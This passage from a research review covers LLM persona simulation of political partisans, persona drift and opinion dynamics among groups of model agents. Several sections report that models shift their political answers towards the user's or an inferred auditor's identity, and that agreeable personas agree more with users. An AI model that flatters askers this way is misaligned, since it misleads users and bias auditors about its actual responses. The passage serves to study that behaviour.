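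When a model received both cues, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, well below the sum of the separate shifts, which was 6.6 to 10.5 points. When the cues conflicted, the shift sometimes followed the user's identity. After a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about seven points to the right. These estimates are rough because the judges agreed less when both cues were present, and their average scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.63.

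### A persona changes the starting point

Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and repeated the experiment. The table shows how much of the variance in the comments' political scores each factor explained:

| | Persona | User's identity | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
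| Qwen3 32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% |

Most of the remaining variance came from differences between the dilemmas. The persona had the largest influence in three models, while the user's identity mattered slightly more in the other two.

But the persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user moved the answer, so the effects of persona and user were roughly additive. Suppose a conservative persona scores 4 when it knows nothing about the user, and the user's identity shifts the score by 3 points in either direction. The persona will score 7 with a conservative user and 1 with a progressive one. It stays right of centre both times, but how conservative it appears depends heavily on the user.

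Real respondents also adapt to interviewers, so some of this movement could be realistic, but there was no human comparison to test this. The models were also commenting for a user rather than answering a survey in character. A simulation that never mentions a user might avoid some of the problem, but the model may still infer who is asking.

### An "unprompted" answer also has an audience

Researchers who audit models for political bias usually ask survey questions without giving the model a persona or any information about the user, and treat the answers as the model's own position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested this practice on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in April 2026.

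One study used the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and changed only a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It then checked whether each model answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

| Who was asking | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
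| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models gave a university researcher studying AI almost the same answers as they gave when the asker wasn't identified. A conservative asker moved each model's figure by 28 to 62 percentage points. On average, answers moved eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. Part of this asymmetry is a ceiling effect, since answers that already resemble Democrats' have little room to move further left.

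Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models assumed a left-leaning asker by default, so they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When no asker was specified, 75% of the models' choices were the option Democrats prefer, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

This is suggestive, but a model might assume that the asker wants whichever answer the model considers right. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the average political rating was 3.9, almost at the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

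The answers still leaned left when the asker was introduced as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". These introductions changed the answers' average distance from Democrats' answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.469 when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. So the lean probably doesn't come only from tailoring answers to an auditor presumed to be left-wing, and Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt.

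The conservative sentence is slightly ambiguous too, because a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as a persona to adopt rather than a description of the asker. Introducing the asker as a researcher from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced a smaller shift in the same direction. That introduction is hard to mistake for a persona, so at least some of the effect is probably adaptation to the asker.

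Many persona studies use the model's answers without a persona as a baseline. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, measured how much a persona improved on it. If the baseline depends on who is asking, so does the persona's apparent effect. Suppose 75% of a model's answers without a persona are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', and a Republican persona lowers this to 30%, an apparent effect of 45 points. If the figure without a persona is also 30% when a conservative asks, the same persona may seem to do nothing. Researchers can check whether the baseline changes by measuring it with several askers.

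### Agreeable personas and sycophancy

A persona's personality can affect how readily the model agrees with the user. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The models rated each persona's agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire. They then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "Don't you agree?" An automatic keyword system scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

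In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. But in the same nine models, the average persona agreed less often than the model did without one. The table gives five examples, of which the first three are among the nine:

| | Agreement without persona | Average agreement with persona | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
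| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona anchors the model's behaviour. Alternatively, the keyword system may have missed agreement that a character expressed in unusual language.

This seems to conflict with the finding that political personas hardly changed how much users swayed the model, but Shah and colleagues measured explicit agreement, not movement along a political scale, and mostly used much smaller models. A model given a persona could avoid explicit agreement while its answers still shift towards the user's position.

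Agreement is an imperfect sign of sycophancy in simulated partisans. A Republican persona that agrees with a conservative user may just be in character. A better test is to have users argue for opposite positions and see whether the same persona agrees with both.

### Measuring consistency in a conversation

A persona can also change over a conversation without any obvious pressure from the user. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of consistency. In each, a judge model compares two texts and returns *J* = 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.

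**Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each of the persona's *T* replies, *r*₁ to *r*_T, with the persona prompt *P*:

(1/*T*) Σₜ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ).

**Line-to-line consistency** compares each reply with all the earlier ones. A reply counts as consistent only if it contradicts none of them:

(1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ), for *t* from 2 to *T* and *i* < *t*.

**Q&A consistency** uses a set of *K* probe questions about the persona, such as whether it enjoys crowded places. The correct answers *a*ₖ come from the prompt. After each reply, a model answers the questions again from the conversation so far, giving *â*ₜₖ:

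(1/*TK*) ΣₜΣₖ *J*(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜₖ).

Abdulhai and colleagues applied these measures to simulated students, therapy patients and chat partners in conversations of up to 60 turns. These are the average scores for the chat partners:

| | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Llama almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its replies conflicted with its persona. In effect, it became a different character and stayed in that role. The Q&A scores are less trustworthy because the judge matched human ratings of Q&A consistency only 50% of the time in these conversations, compared with 94% for line-to-line consistency.

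Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, instead put the probe questions to the persona itself, once before the conversation and again during it. This resembles a test of test-retest reliability, except that a conversation takes place between the two answers. An embedding model *E* converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and

drift = 1 − cos(*E*(first answer), *E*(later answer)).

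The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and rises as they diverge. One cause of drift is echoing, in which a model gradually adopts its partner's language and position. Luo and Laban reduced drift in three models just by relabelling each model's conversation history to mark every message as either its own or its partner's.

### Drift in ordinary conversation

Newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 28 turns. After every four turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, using only the latest messages.

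Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full persona during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35–38%. Telling the model which specific behaviours had faded slowed it by 87%, but nothing stopped it completely.

Asking the persona about itself would have missed this. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), similar personas kept reporting their assigned symptoms accurately while showing fewer and fewer of them in their behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) points out that a model can see the persona prompt when it describes itself, whereas a judge has to infer the traits from what the persona says. If a simulated Republican still calls itself a Republican after an hour, that may show only that the model can read its prompt.

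Symptoms may fade because the conversation has moved to subjects where they are less relevant, rather than because the model has lost the persona. In scripted conversations that kept returning to relevant tasks, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* found little drift among personas with moderate or strong symptoms.

None of these studies compared the decline with that of real students. For partisans, some fading could even be an improvement, since Michailidis and colleagues suspect that personas make politics too prominent in the first place. A real Democrat may talk about gardening for half an hour without mentioning a party. The more worrying kind of drift is a change in the position that the persona takes when politics comes up again. (Losing a position in a discussion with other personas is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

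### Do stated traits predict behaviour?

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personas behave as their own survey answers would suggest, using nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each persona rated its opinion on a topic from 1 to 5 and received an openness score based on its answers to nine questions about how easily others change its mind. Some personas also had a stance, such as "You are a liberal Democrat".

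The personas then discussed the topic in pairs, and a judge model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the results with six patterns they derived from theories of human behaviour. The middle column gives the results for Gemma 3 12B.

| Expected pattern | Result | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with closer opinions agree more | Yes (3.76 for identical opinions, 1.90 for opposite ones) | 5 of 9 |
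| More open pairs agree more | Yes | 7 of 9 |
| Strong stances help like-minded pairs agree and make opposed pairs disagree | Agreement rose in both cases | 1 of 9 |
| Shared dislike unites a pair as much as shared liking | No (2.6 compared with 4.8) | 0 of 9 |
| The topic makes no difference to pairs with identical opinions | It changed agreement by up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

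Most of the models got the broad patterns right but failed the more detailed tests. Oddly, personas that held opposite opinions and had described themselves as hard to persuade ended up agreeing more than open-minded ones did.

The study had no human participants, so the expected patterns are predictions, and some are debatable. For example, two people who both give taxes a 4 could still argue about which taxes to raise, so the topic might matter for real pairs too. The judge may also have mistaken a negative tone for disagreement when both personas disliked something. The study is good evidence that a persona's survey answers can poorly predict how it behaves in conversation, but weaker evidence about how far that behaviour is from a real person's.

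### How a caricature can pass every check

A persona prompt might describe a 58-year-old strong Republican who thinks the government spends too much. In a questionnaire, the persona answers that it rarely changes its mind. An interviewer then argues for higher federal spending, for repairing the bridge the persona crosses on the way to work, and for reopening a local veterans' clinic. Each time, the persona replies that this is another waste of taxpayers' money.

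A real person with the same profile and questionnaire answers also opposes higher federal spending, but wants the bridge repaired and the clinic reopened. A strict judge, which treats support for any spending as out of character, would score the two like this:

| Check | Persona | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| Replies consistent with the profile | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Later replies consistent with all earlier ones | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
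| "Is government spending a waste?", before and after | "Yes", then "Yes" | "Yes", then "It depends" |
| Disagrees with the interviewer, as low openness predicts | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The persona gets full marks and the real person scores poorly. A more lenient judge would accept the bridge and the clinic as reasonable exceptions, but would still give the persona full marks. None of these checks can detect that the persona is too consistent.

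Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalise justified changes of mind. This risk matters more when a model is trained to score well on such a measure. They trained Llama to maximise prompt-to-line consistency, which raised its score by 21–59%, depending on the task. They did not train any partisan personas, but the same reward could train a model simulating a Republican to give the party's answer to every question, which would worsen the excess constraint described earlier.

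Researchers could avoid this by scoring transcripts of real partisans with the same measures, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did with real survey answers. If real Republicans' replies match their profiles 80% of the time, simulated Republicans' replies should match at about the same rate, and a score of 100% would be a warning sign.

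## How is opinion change measured in a population of models?

Researchers give each agent a starting opinion, let the agents exchange messages for several rounds, and ask them all the same questions after every round. They then measure how far the opinions are from each other and from where they began. The results vary greatly between language models. They also mean little without a control run in which the agents receive no messages, because opinions can converge or split even if the agents never influence each other.

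### Setting up the discussion

The most careful comparison of models so far comes from Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. Their ten agents discussed whether governments should subsidise electric cars, in four steps:

1. Each agent received a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who is sceptical of electric cars, and a starting opinion between −1 (subsidies are wasteful) and +1 (large subsidies are urgent).
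2. The researchers decided who would hear whom. In the main version, every agent heard all the others. In another version, each agent named the peers it took seriously and heard only those.
3. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a statement after reading the previous round's statements.
4. After each round, every agent rated the same six claims about subsidies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

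Three of the claims favour subsidies and three oppose them. If all six count equally, an agent's opinion is

*x* = (1/6) Σₖ *s*ₖ (*q*ₖ − 4) / 3,

where *q*ₖ is the rating of claim *k*, and *s*ₖ is +1 for a favourable claim and −1 for an unfavourable one. An agent that gives 6 to the favourable claims and 3 to the unfavourable ones scores +0.5. An agent that gives 6 to everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing doesn't look like support for subsidies.

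Other studies measure agents' opinions differently, and the method can affect the result. Some use a second program to score the agents' messages. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), an agent moves one step towards a peer on a seven-point scale if it accepts the peer's argument, and one step away if it rejects it. The researchers' rule therefore fixes the size of every change.

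The answer format also affects how much agents agree. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 agents without personas discuss how much money to give a project. They mostly reached consensus when they had to choose full, partial or no funding, but their final opinions varied more when they could answer in their own words.

### Describing the change

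Four measures cover most of what researchers want to know. For *n* agents with opinions *x*ᵢ(*t*) in round *t*, where *T* is the final round:

- **Dispersion** is the standard deviation of the agents' opinions in one round, √[(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x̄*(*t*))²], where *x̄* is their average.
- **Average displacement** is how far agents end up from their starting opinions, (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ(*T*) − *x*ᵢ(0)|.
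- **Sign retention** is the share of agents that end on the side where they started.
- The **homophily index** measures whether agents prefer to listen to the like-minded. It is the average difference of opinion with peers an agent ignores, minus the average difference with peers it listens to. A positive value means that agents tend to choose peers who agree with them.

Suppose four agents start at +0.8, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.8, which gives a dispersion of 0.63. Here are four possible endings:

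| Final opinions | Dispersion | Average displacement | Sign retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.2, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| +0.8, +0.8, +0.8, +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| −0.8, −0.4, +0.4, +0.8 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0% |

Dispersion is zero both when everyone compromises and when one side wins completely. In the last row it hasn't changed at all, although every agent has switched sides. (An agent that ends at exactly 0 counts as having left its side.)

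High dispersion doesn't necessarily mean that a population has split into separate camps. In 991 simulations of 100-agent societies, *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that societies with more varied personalities had more dispersed opinions but were less segregated. Societies with similar personalities tended to form echo chambers in which most agents agreed.

### Three classical models of opinion change

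Social scientists described the spread of opinions with equations long before language models existed. Three of these models are still the standard reference.

In the DeGroot model (1974), each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Under mild conditions, repeated averaging brings the whole group to a single opinion.

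The Friedkin–Johnsen model (1990) adds a lasting attachment to the starting opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *a*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(0),

where *a*ᵢ is the agent's openness to influence, from 0 to 1. At *a*ᵢ = 1 this is the DeGroot model, and at *a*ᵢ = 0 the agent never changes its mind.

In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore anyone whose opinion is too different from their own. One common version takes a plain average over the peers within a distance *r*:

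*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = average of all *x*ⱼ(*t*) for which |*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ *r*.

Consider two agents that start at +1 and −1 and weight both opinions equally:

| Model | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0 | 0 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, with half the weight on the starting opinion | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bounded confidence, *r* = 1 | +1 | −1 |

In the DeGroot model, both agents move to the average, 0, and stay there. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the first agent adds half of that average to half of its starting opinion, which gives +0.5, and the second agent likewise moves to −0.5. These opinions still average 0, so the next round changes nothing and the disagreement is permanent. In the bounded confidence model, the agents are 2 points apart, which is too far for either to influence the other.

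All three models only average existing opinions, so no agent can move outside the group's starting range, and a group that starts in complete agreement can't move at all. If language models leave that range or move away from complete agreement, something other than averaging must be affecting them.

### Fitting the models to real runs

To fit one of these equations, researchers take the opinions in one round, use the equation to predict the next round, and choose the parameters that make the squared errors as small as possible. An equation with more parameters almost always fits better, so they compare equations with a score that penalises extra parameters. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion. In its usual form for this kind of fit, it is

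BIC = *m* ln(*SSE* / *m*) + *k* ln(*m*),

where *SSE* is the sum of squared errors, *m* is the number of predictions and *k* is the number of parameters. Lower is better. Ten agents over 20 rounds give 200 predictions, so an extra parameter must reduce the first term by at least 5.3 to be worth including.

They also tried equations in which no agent changes its opinion, all agents drift towards the same point, or agents move towards the ends of the scale. As a harder test, they gave each equation only the starting opinions and used it to predict the whole discussion. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the typical error was 0.12, compared with 0.38 when assuming no change. For Claude Sonnet 5, the best equation's error was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.26 when assuming no change.

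An earlier study found more support for the classical models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss a fictional man called Noah for 20 rounds and scored the sentiment of their messages. They concluded that most models' opinions largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, with Mistral Large the main exception. The average openness to influence was between 0.82 and 0.98.

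However, they built the attachment to starting opinions into the experiment by keeping each agent's first message in its prompt. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* also disputes the conclusion, finding that the equation holds only for model families that are drawn back to their stated starting opinion. Other families are drawn to a different position, which can take them outside the range of starting opinions.

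### Six models, one set of rules

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the same discussion with six language models, one model per group. The agents' opinions moved closer together in every group, with dispersion falling from 0.47 to between 0.08 and 0.36. The researchers then repeated the surveys without discussion. The agents still saw their own recent opinions but didn't write or read any statements.

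This table shows the final dispersion. Some of the figures without discussion are calculated from the reported differences.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
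| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |

Compared with the no-discussion control, discussion had its largest effect on GPT-4.1. Its agents moved further apart without discussion, while Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much whether or not they had a discussion. The first column alone makes GPT-4.1's agents seem stubborn and Opus 5's seem easy to persuade.

### Do committed personas hold their position?

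The personas in that experiment had an opinion but no strong commitment to it. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tried ten committed ones, five on each side, such as a climate scientist who sees subsidies as a moral necessity. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, the models differed:

| Model | Sign retention with discussion | Average displacement with discussion | Average displacement without |
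|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The GPT-4.1 and Gemini populations remained split into two clearly separate camps, while 40% of Opus 5's agents left their side. About half of those crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended at exactly 0.

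Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift" and attribute it to interaction. Interaction probably explains part of it, but their control doesn't prove that. Without discussion, Opus 5's agents still moved half as far as they did with it, so they were stable only in the sense that they stayed on the same side. The control also removed both the agents' own writing and the messages from other agents. In the Korean debates described earlier, agents that wrote alone in sealed monologues often changed sides, whereas just asking them again had little effect. Having the committed personas write statements that nobody else reads would show how much of the drift comes from their peers.

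### What it took to keep opinions apart

When agents could choose whom to hear, the homophily index was 0.49 for GPT-4.1, 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, and close to zero for Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4.1 agents' opinions were more dispersed after selective listening than after full discussion (0.44 compared with 0.34), but still slightly less dispersed than at the start.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues interpret this as a difference in the models' tendency to seek out agreement. But the index uses distances on the opinion scale, so it can't be large once a group mostly agrees. The low values could partly result from consensus rather than cause it.

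Among the less committed personas, only one form of discussion increased disagreement above its starting level. When the researchers gave agents group labels based on their initial opinions and had them give more weight to their own group, GPT-4.1's dispersion rose from 0.47 to 0.58. However, the same personas reached 0.60 without any discussion, so the labels may only have stopped discussion from pulling the agents together. GPT-4.1's committed personas also moved further apart during ordinary discussion, as the average opinion of those in favour of subsidies rose from +0.67 to +0.91. But they too ended further apart without discussion, with a dispersion of 0.85 compared with 0.75 after discussion.

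No population polarised when every agent started at a neutral 0. After 30 rounds, dispersion was about 0.03, whether agents heard everyone or chose their peers. None of the tested groups polarised even when each agent listened only to the single most convincing peer.

These results come from only five runs per model in the main experiment and as few as three elsewhere. The experiments covered only two issues, both economic. On the second, a four-day working week, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83), but GPT-4.1's final dispersion was just 0.21, and the best-fitting equation changed for some models. The general pattern also held after doubling the number of agents and rounds for the five models retested. No human groups were tested, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1's firmness or Opus 5's flexibility is more realistic.

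### Consensus or polarisation?

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether groups of agents agree or divide. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found consensus among ten GPT-3.5 agents, which had detailed personas and started with opinions spread evenly from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its opinion. All 15 topics had a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, and the agents tended to converge on the truth whatever their persona.

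Chuang and colleagues could prevent this by instructing agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Without the instruction, the dispersion fell from 1.49 to about 0.6. With the strongest version, it ended at 1.24 when the agents discussed false claims and 1.52 when they discussed true ones, so the instruction mostly preserved the initial disagreement rather than creating more. The researchers also came close to dictating the result, since they told agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs".

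Agents can also converge because of an imbalance between accepting and rejecting arguments, according to Bin Tareaf's summary of *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and others, 2025). The agents in that study had no distinct personalities, and any agent could meet any other.

Cau and colleagues later added networks and asked agents whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. At the start, half of the 100 agents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. With Llama 3.2 3B, opinions shifted towards agreement, and did so faster when the two groups had more contact. With Gemma 3 4B, the population stayed split almost exactly in half in every network. Opinions began to shift only when the researchers told agents what their neighbours thought.

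In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of ChatGPT agents that had political opinions but no other persona. The agents gave reasons for their opinions, chose whom to contact, and tried to persuade each other. They split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp instead of reaching consensus. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party preference, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control.

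| Study | Starting opinions | Who hears whom | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Spread evenly | Random pairs | Consensus near the truth |
| Cau and colleagues (2026) | Two opposite extremes | Neighbours in a fixed network | Depends on the model |
| Piao and colleagues | Bell curve, 40% neutral | Network that agents reshape | Two camps |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Spread evenly | Everyone | Less disagreement |
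| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | All neutral | Everyone or chosen peers | Consensus |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Piao and colleagues describe polarisation as emerging from interaction, but 60% of their agents already leaned to one side. When the researchers replaced the network, in which agents chose their contacts, with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate. Polarisation may therefore need both some initial disagreement and the freedom to choose one's contacts.

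That can't be the whole explanation, since selective listening did not increase disagreement in the smaller experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues. The two studies also differ in model, issue, personas and number of agents, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

### When a shared bias looks like persuasion

Agents in these experiments are usually copies of the same model, so their opinions may all drift in the same direction for reasons unrelated to each other's arguments. This drift can look exactly like social influence.

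If the two agents at +1 and −1 each give 75% of the weight to their own opinion and 25% to the other's, their opinions become ±0.5 after one round, ±0.25 after two, and so on towards 0. The opinions would be the same if the agents never communicated but both moved halfway towards the model's preferred answer, 0, in every round, so no statistical fit to these numbers can tell the two explanations apart.

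A different starting point can distinguish mutual influence from the shared bias. If the agents begin at +1 and +0.5, mutual influence takes them to +0.75, but the shared bias still takes them to 0.

In all five runs with Claude Opus 5 agents, the equation that best fitted their discussions was Friedkin–Johnsen, which assumes that agents average each other's opinions. But the agents converged just as much without any discussion, so a good fit to this equation is not evidence of social influence.

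As in the Korean debates, groups that start in agreement show bias most clearly. When all of Chuang and colleagues' agents began by strongly believing that global warming is a hoax, their average opinion still moved from +2 to −1.3. Agents also moved towards the truth when they were questioned repeatedly without any contact with each other.

Piao and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of agents with the same opinion. Some right-leaning agents switched to the left after talking to each other, but no left-leaning agents switched to the right. The researchers then had agents check their messages and opinions for consistency with their current position, and the two camps became about equal in size. They concluded that the polarisation itself came from interaction. However, the check removed only 9–52% of the inconsistency, and telling agents to be consistent with their position could help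 keep the camps apart. Running the same agents without messages would be a more direct test.

Cau and colleagues' results with Llama also suggest a bias. In one version, only ten of the 100 agents began by agreeing that the ship was the same, and every agent had access to its neighbours' opinions. Agreement still became dominant in every network except the completely segregated one. Pressure to join the majority should have favoured disagreement in the more segregated networks, where most agents had mainly like-minded neighbours.

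### Estimating bias and influence separately

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put a number on each force. Agents sat on a square grid, saw whether their four neighbours had chosen yes or no, and chose one themselves. If *k* is the number of neighbours that said yes minus the number that said no, the model is

ln[*P*(yes) / *P*(no)] = 2(*h* + *Jk*),

where *h* is the bias towards yes and *J* is the influence of each neighbour. In all three small models tested, *h* was much larger than *J*. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, *h* was about 2.8 and *J* about 0.35. Even if all four neighbours said no, the equation gives a 94% chance that the agent would say yes.

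Comparing *h* with *J* slightly exaggerates the imbalance, because four neighbours together can contribute 1.4, or half the bias. The agents were also only choosing between two words, with no topic to discuss, so the same model could behave differently in a political argument.

Testing agents on both a statement and its opposite can separate a bias towards agreeing from a bias towards the truth. An agent that tends to agree will support both "the climate is warming" and "the climate is not warming", while one biased towards the truth will support only the first. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such pairs of statements in conversations between two agents, together with a statistical model of how far each agent's opinion shifts in response to the other.

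In the study by Chuang and colleagues, the agents' average final opinion was −1.33 on false claims and +0.52 on true ones. If two biases add up to produce these averages, the agents had a bias of about 0.93 towards the truth and a separate bias of about 0.41 towards disagreeing with any claim. A study that used only false claims would have overstated their bias towards the truth.

Measuring agents individually may not predict what a group will do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, reverse it or create a new one. The effect changes irregularly with group size, so a result from ten agents may not hold for a thousand.

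### How much variety do groups lose?

Fadel and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of groups with isolated agents, using three small open models. Each group of 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or party politics for ten rounds. In the comparison runs, the same agents wrote alone, as in the sealed monologues.

The variance in opinions fell by 44% even among the isolated agents. It fell by 70% in groups where each agent read about six others, mostly close neighbours, and by 86% where each agent read all the others.

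Isolated agents lost almost all of this variety between the first and second rounds and then stayed where they were, while the groups continued to converge. The early loss may come partly from the prompts, because only the first one told agents to match the strength of their language to their assigned opinion. Without that instruction, a strong supporter may have sounded more moderate.

The groups usually didn't converge on a middle position. In 53 of 108 runs, every agent that still took a side ended on the same one, although the two sides had started equal in size. In 21 of those runs, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. Ordinary averaging can't produce this from a balanced group unless the agents ignore everyone except the most extreme members.

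Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the prompts to preserve variety. The most successful hid who wrote each argument, shuffled the arguments, and let an agent change its mind only if it moved in the same direction when it read them in a different order. This kept more variance than the ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs, but mostly delayed the loss of variance by about a round.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, compared language agents with numerical agents that followed the Friedkin–Johnsen equation. Both began with opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. After every round, each agent connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own starting opinion, which should help disagreement survive. But the final variance was lower among the language agents (0.26 on gun control and 0.35 on abortion) than among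 the numerical agents (0.62 and 0.58).

The language agents moved much further from their starting opinions than the numerical agents did. Some of this movement may be measurement error, because a separate program estimated the language agents' opinions from their writing, while the numerical agents' opinions were exact. If an agent's text expressed its starting opinion imperfectly, the difference would count as a change of opinion. Using the same program to score the opening statements the agents wrote before reading anything would show how large this error is.

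## Which methods bring simulated partisans closer to real ones?

The largest improvements have come from giving a model relevant information about a real person, such as a long interview and answers to related questions. Without such data, researchers can make a simulated public less uniform by giving each persona some lasting disagreements with its party. Both methods reduce the main errors but don't eliminate them. In the few tests on opinion change, the personas still reacted too strongly.

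| Method | Information it needs | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting disagreements with the party | Published results for each question, split by party | Opinions that are too consistent across issues |
| Long life stories | Only demographics and party | Unrealistic views of the opposing party |
| Interviews and survey answers | Up to several hours of each person's time | Errors about individuals, excess consistency |
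| One related belief | One relevant answer per person | Errors about closely connected beliefs |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Other people's answers to the same questions, or meeting transcripts | The same errors as interviews, or an unrealistic way of speaking |
| Calibration | Published percentages | Wrong percentages |

Deleting partisan statements and rearranging the prompt need no extra data, but in the experiments described earlier, neither corrected all the errors at once.

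### Personas that disagree with their party

Bang and colleagues call their method Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP). It adds random but permanent differences between personas, without using any individual's survey answers:

1. Start with the same demographic and political profile as in their tests of ordinary personas.
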